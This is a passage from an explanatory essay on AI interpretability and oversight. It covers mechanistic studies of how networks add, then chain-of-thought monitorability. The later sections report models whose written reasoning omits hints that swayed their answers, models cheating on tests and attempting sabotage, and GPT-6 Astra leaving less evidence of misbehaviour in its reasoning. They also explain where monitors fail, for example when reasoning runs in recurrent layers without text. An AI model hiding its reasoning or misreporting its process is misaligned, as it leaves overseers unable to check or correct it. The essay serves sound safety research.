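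However, the gap depends on how long the descriptions are. There are enough strings of 216 characters to give each of the 10³⁰⁸ properties its own, although most would be arbitrary codes from which a reader would learn nothing. With more units, even a code becomes impractical. For 300 on-off units, a complete list of the states that have a property would take 2³⁰⁰ yes-or-no answers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

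### Which properties a network uses

The same calculation applies to ten light switches on a wall. They also have 1,024 settings and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. Almost none of those properties can be described in 100 characters, but an electrician still understands the switches. She does not need to describe an arbitrary collection of settings, because nothing in the building depends on one. The argument applies to any system with many states, including a human brain, so it does not show that learned systems in particular are alien.

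Pierucci and colleagues concede that most properties are arbitrary divisions of the possible states, which the model does not use, and that these should not count as representations. They say it is an empirical question whether any representations lie beyond human concepts.

The argument is also limited because a real network could not compute a property that has no finite description. A trained network's weights are a finite list of numbers, so any property it detects by its own arithmetic can be described exactly as "the states that make this neuron active when one runs this program." The problem for an overseer is that an exact description can still be useless to her, and counting descriptions does not show how often that happens.

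The more useful part of the proposal is a way to search for xeno-representations. Pierucci and colleagues would start from the model's activations, without deciding in advance what to look for. A pattern would be a promising candidate if it stayed stable across contexts and had consistent effects when researchers altered it, but attempts to say what it represents gave weak or conflicting answers.

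One of their hypothetical examples is a pattern that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter "a". It would be bizarre for a model to represent this, but anyone can understand it. Another is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People might call this "violated expectation", but the model could be tracking something more specific that the phrase only approximates.

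Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In a network, both could correspond to points in the same space, so there would be a point halfway between them. They recognise that the existence of this point is not interesting in itself. It would matter only if the network used it, for example if steering the model towards it produced a stable and specific change in what the model wrote.

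A search of this kind could identify good candidates, but it could not easily prove that a concept is alien. Failed explanations are weak evidence, and no number of them would be proof, because one later success would show that people can understand the concept. The lack of confirmed cases does not prove that alien concepts don't exist, particularly if current methods mostly find the concepts that researchers already had in mind.

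Even so, the search could be useful for safety. Developers test models for kinds of bad behaviour that people can name, such as deception and seeking power. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal variable that combines whether there is oversight, which tools are available and how far the task has progressed, and that fits none of these names. If it reliably predicted harmful actions, engineers could monitor it before anyone had a name for it. Monitoring it would be worthwhile whether it was alien or merely unfamiliar.

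### Whether explanations have to be perfect

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a stronger claim than Pierucci and colleagues. He argues that some decisions of an advanced AI system are impossible to explain in a way that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible, and he calls this unexplainability. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no person can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

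His basic example is another mortgage application. A network uses a hundred facts about the applicant to make a decision. An explanation that lists every fact and its weight would be accurate but not very useful. One that mentions only the two most important facts would be easy to understand, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation has to give up either accuracy or comprehensibility.

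Yampolskiy supports this by noting that some strings have no shorter description. An explanation should be shorter than the full model but keep all the information relevant to the decision, so he infers that some decisions will have no short and accurate explanation. But trained networks have structure that random strings lack, and the fact about strings does not show that any of the networks' decisions are incompressible. Yampolskiy also considers whether a system could make only decisions it can explain, and objects that such a system would not always make the best decision. That would be a real drawback in some cases, though an overseer might reasonably accept a slightly worse decision that she could check.

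Yampolskiy also appeals to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. The comparison does not fit the question of how a system reached its decision, because once a network has produced an output, a complete record of its arithmetic proves that this input leads to that output. Gödel's theorem could at most prevent a proof that the decision was correct. The machine would then have no proof from those axioms either, and overseers rarely ask for one. A doctor who recommends an operation, for example, gives good reasons for it without proving that it is the best choice.

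The argument from intelligence is easier to relate to experience. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, parents give a very simple answer because the child could not follow a full one. Yampolskiy expects that a superintelligent machine would have to simplify its explanations for adults in the same way. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high, and thinks the limit may be much lower in practice. However, IQ scores rank people against each other rather than measuring the difficulty of concepts, and nobody knows which concepts would require an IQ of 250. People also work in groups, write things down and spend years on a problem. Yampolskiy grants that with infinite time people could in theory comprehend what such machines produce, but he thinks the difference in memory and speed would prevent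 this in practice. The worry is reasonable, but a practical limit does not show that understanding is impossible in principle.

The main objection to Yampolskiy is that his standard of accuracy is too strict, because useful explanations always leave things out. A doctor who says that a patient fainted because she was dehydrated ignores nearly everything else in the patient's body, but the explanation is still true and the patient can act on it. Yampolskiy says that his result also applies to people, who cannot, for example, explain how they recognise a face. If so, the result does not show that machines are especially alien, and people explain things to each other successfully despite it.

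An explanation can also be completely accurate while leaving out information. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her mortgage if she had owed £5,000 less and nothing else had changed. The bank can check this by rerunning the network with only that number changed. If the network then approves the mortgage, the statement is exactly true, even though it leaves out the other 99 facts. Yampolskiy himself says an explanation should retain only the relevant information, and what is relevant depends on what the applicant wants to know.

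Yampolskiy is right that a simplified explanation may omit the part that matters most. Suppose a rule based on two facts gives the same answer as the network for 970 out of 1,000 new applications. If nearly all of the other 30 applicants live in the same neighbourhood and the network rejected them, an overseer who relies on the rule could miss discrimination. Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced system could invent believable explanations and tailor them to the listener. An overseer therefore has to test a simplified explanation on cases that the system did not choose.

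## What researchers have found inside trained networks

Researchers have worked out in detail how parts of several trained networks operate. Some of the methods they found in these networks are easy to follow once explained, while others consist of patterns that people can measure but have not managed to describe.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-understood case is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after reaching a limit, much as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the numbers 0 to 112 and trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorised these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, so it must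 have found a general method.

The method turns addition into rotation. On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30 degrees from the last, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The two angles add up to 450 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 90, which is the position of 3.

A network can only multiply, add and apply simple rules, so this one represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which fix a point on the circle. It then combines the points using two identities from school trigonometry:

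cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 210 and 240 degrees, the first line gives (−0.87)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.87) = 0. The second gives (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.87)(−0.87), which is 1 apart from rounding error. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock face, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 are close behind at 0.87. The network gets a clearer winner by using several circles at once, with a different number of degrees per step on each. Suppose a second circle moves 150 degrees per hour:

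| Answer | 30 degrees per hour | 150 degrees per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five circles.

The researchers had several kinds of evidence for this account. The activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased, as one would expect if the numbers lay on circles. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, one for each circle. The quantities those weights extract from the neurons closely matched the trigonometric formulas, which explained more than 90% of the variation. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies from its calculation, but it improved slightly when they removed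 the other 95% of frequencies.

These removal tests matter because any correct method of adding gives the same answers, so the network's answers alone could not have confirmed the rotation account. The account also predicts what happens when somebody alters the network, so it is explanatorily faithful as well as behaviourally faithful.

Few people would have guessed that a network would add numbers by rotation, but the method uses concepts people already had, and anyone who can read a clock can follow the main idea. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with laying numbers end to end along a line, as on a slide rule, and describes rotation as the smarter choice because angles wrap round automatically.

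Another network may add using what researchers call the "pizza" algorithm, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes as an alternative to the clock method that networks can learn, sometimes alongside it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) says that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms, although it argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a very different kind of system, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. An overseer who understands one network therefore has a good first guess about how the next one works, but she still has to check it.

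### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and their circuits are much harder to isolate. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how groups of features affect one another. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes one of its first results. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line ending in "rabbit". Claude had begun to represent possible rhymes at the line break, before it wrote the new line. This strategy is easy to follow because human poets also pick rhymes in advance.

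*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95.

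When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This explanation is easy to follow and gives the right number, but it doesn't match the process they found. The model's training text included many people's explanations of addition. The model had also learned to produce correct sums, but nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

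The difference could matter to someone who has to predict the model's mistakes. The sum 31 + 52 involves no carrying, so a person who sometimes forgets to carry will still get 83. A system that poorly estimates the size of the sum could get the last digit right but answer 73 or 93.

Both paths are easy to understand, and people sometimes also estimate an answer and check its last digit. But the evidence is less complete than it is for modular addition. Anthropic's method replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the clearest examples may not be typical.

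### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that several open language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method. These heuristics are carried out by a large set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the problem and make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron is active in subtraction problems whose answer lies between about 150 and 180.

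For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron favours the correct answer, 158, along with about 30 other numbers. Suppose a second neuron favours answers ending in 8, which narrows these to 158, 168 and 178, and a third favours answers between 140 and 160. Together the three would pick out 158, although none of them subtracts in the usual sense. The researchers tested this account by disabling neurons whose patterns matched a problem, which reduced accuracy on that problem more than disabling other neurons did.

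Each of these rules is easy to understand. But the answer depends on how strongly many rules favour each number, so anyone trying to predict an error has to know nearly all of them and add up their effects. An overseer would have the same problem here as with the bank's thousands of clues about a card payment, even though none of the rules involves an alien concept.

Kantamneni and Tegmark give an account of the same behaviour that is easier to understand in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They report that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a version of the clock method. Two of the models they studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, also appear in the work on heuristics. The accounts may be compatible, since neurons that each respond to a narrow set of inputs could together perform a rotation. If so, how easily people can follow the model's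 arithmetic depends partly on whether someone has found the shorter description, and it would be premature to conclude from a list of heuristics that no shorter description exists.

### Patterns in images that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide better candidates for unfamiliar concepts. Tiny alterations to an image can flip a classifier's answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the classifier was often responding to patterns that people don't notice but that do help distinguish dogs from cats. Many people had regarded these adversarial images as evidence of a defect.

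Their definitions make this precise. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image x. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average of

min over δ of y · f(x + δ)

is also positive. Here δ is any change to the image small enough to fall within a set limit, and the minimum picks out the most damaging one. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second test.

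Ilyas and colleagues then trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled. For example, they slightly altered an image of a dog until an existing classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat". In one version, all images of a given class were given the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the pictures went with the wrong class. The network, trained only on these pictures, still correctly classified 44% of ordinary images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. It must have learned patterns from the small alterations that also help classify ordinary photographs.

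Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that one can also construct adversarial images that don't carry useful features of this kind, so some are bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. This suggests that many of these features are useful for a particular kind of training rather than for any system that learns about the visual world.

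People may also be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People's choices matched a network's more often than chance would predict, even when the changes were very small. The changes affected people much less than they affect a network, though, and a pattern can influence people's choices without their having a concept of it.

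Of the findings so far, non-robust features come closest to the definition of an alien concept, because they affect decisions and lack a good description in human terms. But nobody has shown that people could not learn them with suitable training or instruments. Instead of trying to understand them, engineers can train a classifier to withstand small alterations to its inputs, which makes it rely more on visible features but usually makes it less accurate.

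### Human concepts in a chess network

Lomasov and colleagues found that their probes detected six human ideas less accurately in the deeper layers of a chess network, and they took this as a sign of alien thinking. The way they trained the probes gives more reasons to be cautious about that interpretation.

The researchers used three kinds of probe. Two read the activations at a single token, where the network estimates how good a move is. The third read all 79 tokens in a layer, or 79 × 1,024 = 80,896 numbers for each position. It performed worst, even though its input included everything the other two read. On knight outposts in standard chess, it was 62% accurate, against 84% for the best method. A likely explanation is that about 1,500 labelled positions were too few to train a probe on so many numbers. A low score can therefore mean that the probe failed to find a concept that was present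 in the network.

For several concepts, probes trained only on Chess960, the chess variant with shuffled starting positions, did worse at recognising them in its positions than probes trained on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. But there were only 240 of them, 40 for each concept, and the shortage of examples could explain much of the difference.

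Deeper layers might also contain familiar concepts that were not among the six. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a different chess network. They found that the network represented moves it might make later in the game, and that altering these representations affected its choice of the current move. Thinking ahead is familiar to every chess player, but a probe for knight outposts would not detect it.

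Poor decoding is a reason to look for alien concepts in the deeper layers, but it does not show that they exist. To show that, researchers would have to find something in those layers that affects the choice of move and that strong players cannot learn.

### Whether each neuron has one main concept

These studies all looked at selected behaviours or concepts. A more ambitious approach is to go through a network's neurons one by one and work out what each does. Interpretability researchers originally hoped to do this, but most gave up because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples from an image classifier, in which one neuron was strongly active on pictures of lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, tall birds and combination locks.

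The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 512 neurons form 130,816. On this view, a single neuron is the wrong thing to interpret, which is why many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

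Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish this view but argued against it in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He re-examined a famous neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

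thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's main figures. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's original concept grows branches. One neuron started with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all.

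Another of his examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but most people understand it at once. If such neurons are typical, people may find it easy to learn many machine concepts that they have no words for.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* emphasises another change in Cammarata's thinking. He used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them more as gates that let some information through and block other information. To explain a neuron, an overseer would therefore need to know both what activates it and how it affects the rest of the calculation.

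Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures.

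The central weakness of the percentages is that somebody with enough imagination can find a common theme in almost any list. "V shape" is a better label than "cat or car" only if it predicts which new pictures will activate the neuron, and the dobermann and the snail are some early evidence that it does. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The neuron might therefore not respond equally to every V shape.

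In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. As thezvi points out, this figure is not directly comparable with the 90% because the two come from different models. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how often another person would agree that a neuron has one main meaning.

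Other findings make part of the claim plausible. Most neurons in the modular addition network handled a single frequency. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) shows that when training data falls into distinct clusters, many neurons in simple networks learn to respond mainly to one cluster, without anyone labelling the clusters. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a month after the essay, describes neurons that often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Cammarata's larger claim, that researchers may understand a whole network in this way, needs support from the technical paper, which had not yet appeared when he published the essay.

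### Whether researchers find only what they look for

Most of the concepts in these studies are ones that people already have or can quickly learn. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. A network could represent an enormous number of distinctions, yet researchers keep reporting familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that the methods are partly responsible. Probes require labels, and although some other methods don't, researchers still tend to credit them for the features that people can name.

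The objection is strong against the chess probes, which could detect only six ideas from a human list, but weaker against the work on modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues did not begin with a list of ways to add. They also explained almost all of the network's behaviour, and removing the frequencies that their account left out did not worsen its performance, so they are unlikely to have missed an important alien concept.

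Sparse autoencoders can partly help researchers interpret larger models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model without choosing the concepts beforehand. But the method could miss concepts that don't fit its assumptions about features, and labels attached afterwards can make features seem more interpretable than they are. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature researchers labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Autoencoders can even extract interpretable-looking features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

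Cammarata's random sample is less selective because it includes the neurons nobody can explain, but someone still has to judge whether each explanation is good enough. He worked with AI tools, and if these are language models trained largely on human text, they may be biased toward familiar labels, as people are.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, shows how researchers could put such readings on a firmer basis, using Python code as the example. To find the neurons that respond to a "for" loop, Wilam generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains real loops. Set B contains the word "for" in some other role, such as in a comment, and set C is ordinary code. If x is a neuron's activation, and μ and σ are its average and its usual spread on set C, the standardised activation is

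z = (x − μ) / σ.

The neuron's entry in the profile is its average z over set A minus its average over set B. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's average response to a real loop exceeds its average response to the word alone by twice its usual spread. Wilam repeats the measurement with new prompts to see how much it varies. He also recomputes the profile with the A and B labels shuffled, and interprets the real profile only if it is clearly stronger than the shuffled ones.

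These controls help separate real responses from accidental ones, but they don't remove the bias that worries Pierucci and colleagues, because the list of concepts comes from Python's grammar. Even a very reliable measurement of how well neurons match human concepts can reveal nothing about the concepts missing from the list.

An unbiased test would start with a random sample of the network's components, including those nobody had named. Researchers would write an explanation of each component and give it to people who had not seen the examples used to write it. These people would predict when the component would be active on new inputs and what removing it would change. A control group would make the same predictions using an explanation of a different component. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the component's own explanation helped.

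The researchers would also need to measure how much each component matters. Suppose people could understand 960 out of 1,000 components, but the other 40 accounted for 30% of the total effect on the network's outputs. People would then understand 96% of the network by number of components, but 70% when components are weighted by effect. The components people failed to understand in the test would be candidates for alien concepts, which researchers could then try to teach with better explanations or more examples.

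Testing components separately would still miss some of the behaviour. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. People might understand each neuron perfectly and never suspect what the two do together. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so researchers would need a way to decide which combinations to test.

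## Whether written reasoning stays readable

Testing every combination of a thousand components is impractical, but an overseer can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. How much she learns depends on whether she can understand the text, whether it accurately describes the process that produced the answer, and whether it covers enough of that process.

### Why it begins in human language

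A language model learns from text that people wrote, including worked solutions and forum arguments. If a user asks it to think step by step, the most likely continuation resembles the reasoning a person would write. Developers now also train reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

They do this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this is a search for the text that best helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, which is a reason to expect the text to be informative. But if the reward depends only on the answer, training also reinforces any odd shorthand in a successful attempt, whether or not people can read it.

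Developers could also grade the written reasoning, but a model might then learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable without changing how it reaches its answers. OpenAI tries to avoid this for that reason, but has disclosed that it accidentally graded written reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

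Generating each token takes time and money, and the resulting pressure for brevity can also change the text. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.1 points for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A model that writes 4,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time averages 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 points. A model that writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time averages 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80. Training would favour the shorter text, even though its answers are right less often and it gives an overseer less to read.

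Some of a model's calculation never becomes text. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token it writes, so it may be able to solve more of a problem in its activations.

### Whether a reader can follow the text

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good written reasoning. The company rewarded correct answers and a basic format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model became good at mathematics, but that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Mixing languages is a fairly mild fault, since a bilingual reader or a translation program can deal with it. To train another model, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly reduced performance.

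R1's text can still be hard to follow because it is so long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested the model on sentences that confuse people. Some were garden path sentences, such as "The old man the boats", which readers have to reread once they realise "man" is the verb. Others were comparative illusions, such as "More people have been to Paris than I have", which sound fine but make no sense. R1 wrote more about both kinds than about similar ordinary sentences, by over 1,000 tokens on average for the illusions, and it generally wrote more where people made more mistakes. But it also repeated its reasoning and often carried on after reaching an answer, even when the sentence was easy. A reader could therefore understand every line and still be unsure which one settled the question.

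For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave difficult science questions to 14 reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ and Anthropic's Claude, and had another language model, GPT-4o, grade the legibility of their reasoning. Except for Claude, the models produced passages in which neither people nor AI monitors could follow the individual lines, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Legibility was worse on harder questions, where an overseer is least able to check the answer independently.

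Jose tested whether the unreadable passages were useful to a model, since an overseer could skip them if they weren't. When the model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests it was using the illegible parts too. However, when Jose sampled many answers to the same question, those with less legible reasoning were neither more nor less accurate.

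These results are hard to reconcile. Cutting passages out of a chain of thought leaves text unlike what the model normally works from, which alone could lower its accuracy. Some of the strange text may also be left over from training. If an odd phrase happened to occur in many successful attempts, training would have reinforced it whether or not it helped. Jose also considers that the passages may have a meaning for the model that readers cannot see. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

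### Whether the text matches the process

Readable reasoning can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often something similar happens. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Another was the answer itself, included in data attached to the question.

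If a model chose the hinted option only when it was given the hint, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and corrected the results for answers that would have switched by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. A reader of the other explanations would have thought that the model had worked out the answer from its knowledge of the subject.

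Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the misleading explanations were not simply too short. More reinforcement learning that rewarded only its answers made Claude mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the experiment is a poor guide to more complicated behaviour because a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. When METR used hints that took several steps to decode, models that relied on them nearly always showed the decoding in their written reasoning. An overseer may therefore miss a simple influence on an answer, such as deference to a professor, but still see a long plan.

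### Why long reasoning has needed text

The structure of a language model explains the difference. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, argues that a long series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the written text. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use activations from earlier ones, but only from lower layers, so a series of steps can only move up through the network and must stop at the top layer. In a standard model, only a written token carries the result back to the bottom layer, where the calculation can continue.

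Suppose a list gives the next stop after each of a hundred towns, and a model has to work out where a traveller will be after 40 stops. If each lookup takes two layers and the model has no shortcut, a model with 60 layers can follow only 30 stops in one forward pass, so it has to write down the thirtieth town and continue from there.

According to the position paper, the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, will probably require long planning of this kind. If so, the conduct that most worries overseers would be the easiest for them to see. But this depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down, and that amount is growing.

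### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, which reads the written reasoning, the system's actions or both. OpenAI's 2025 study used 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the task, as Chen and colleagues did with their hints, and check whether the monitor can tell from the text why the system's behaviour changed.
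- **Process.** Experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would prove a result, and the monitor has to identify the steps the system took.
- **Outcome property.** Researchers independently establish a fact about the result, such as whether a coding system cheated on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the study, combine two success rates into a score called g-mean²:

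g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

If a monitor detects 80 of 100 runs in which a system cheated and clears 90 of 100 honest runs, its g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Plain accuracy would be misleading where cheating is rare. If a system cheats in 5 of 100 runs, a monitor that never flags a run is 95% accurate, but its g-mean² is 0. A monitor that flags every run also has a g-mean² of 0.

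In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the written reasoning than when they saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But monitors did very poorly on a test of whether a model was reasoning about how to please the user. OpenAI tracked two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no significant overall decline in monitorability. On some tasks that could be done without much reasoning, however, the text got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

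The score depends on both the monitor and the system. A more capable monitor can get more out of the same text, so a good score does not mean that a person could reach the same verdict by reading it. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for the score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can repeat much of the work on other models.

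### What GPT-6 Astra leaves out

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra misbehaves in tests, its written reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of this. The Stack quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra often writes shorter chains of thought and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. Like other models, Astra may also change what it writes when it is being watched.

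OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that unwritten reasoning may be a problem mainly on tasks that need less reasoning. If so, an overseer could still read much of the reasoning on very long problems, but not on medium-sized ones that a model can now solve without writing out its steps.

This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI believes, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour left less evidence in the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision six days after release, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability and that readers should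 consider such a result alongside the limits of monitoring.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based on mathematics alone, is 30 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so even the low estimate for Astra is above the 2028 figure.

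The decline has continued since Astra's release. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's later system card, quotes the company's finding that in some tests, monitoring written reasoning works less well on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch certain attempts at sabotage.

### Recurrent depth

Astra also differs from earlier models in its architecture, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. OpenAI gave part of the model recurrent depth, which means that a block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token. The block's output goes straight back into it as lists of numbers, without first becoming a word. Models built this way are also called looped transformers.

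Take the network with 60 layers again, and suppose that it runs its middle 20 layers four times. Each token now passes through

20 + (4 × 20) + 20 = 120

layers, although the network has no more weights than before. At two layers a stop, it could follow the traveller for 60 stops without writing anything, so all 40 stops in the example would fit into one forward pass. An overseer would see only the name of the last town.

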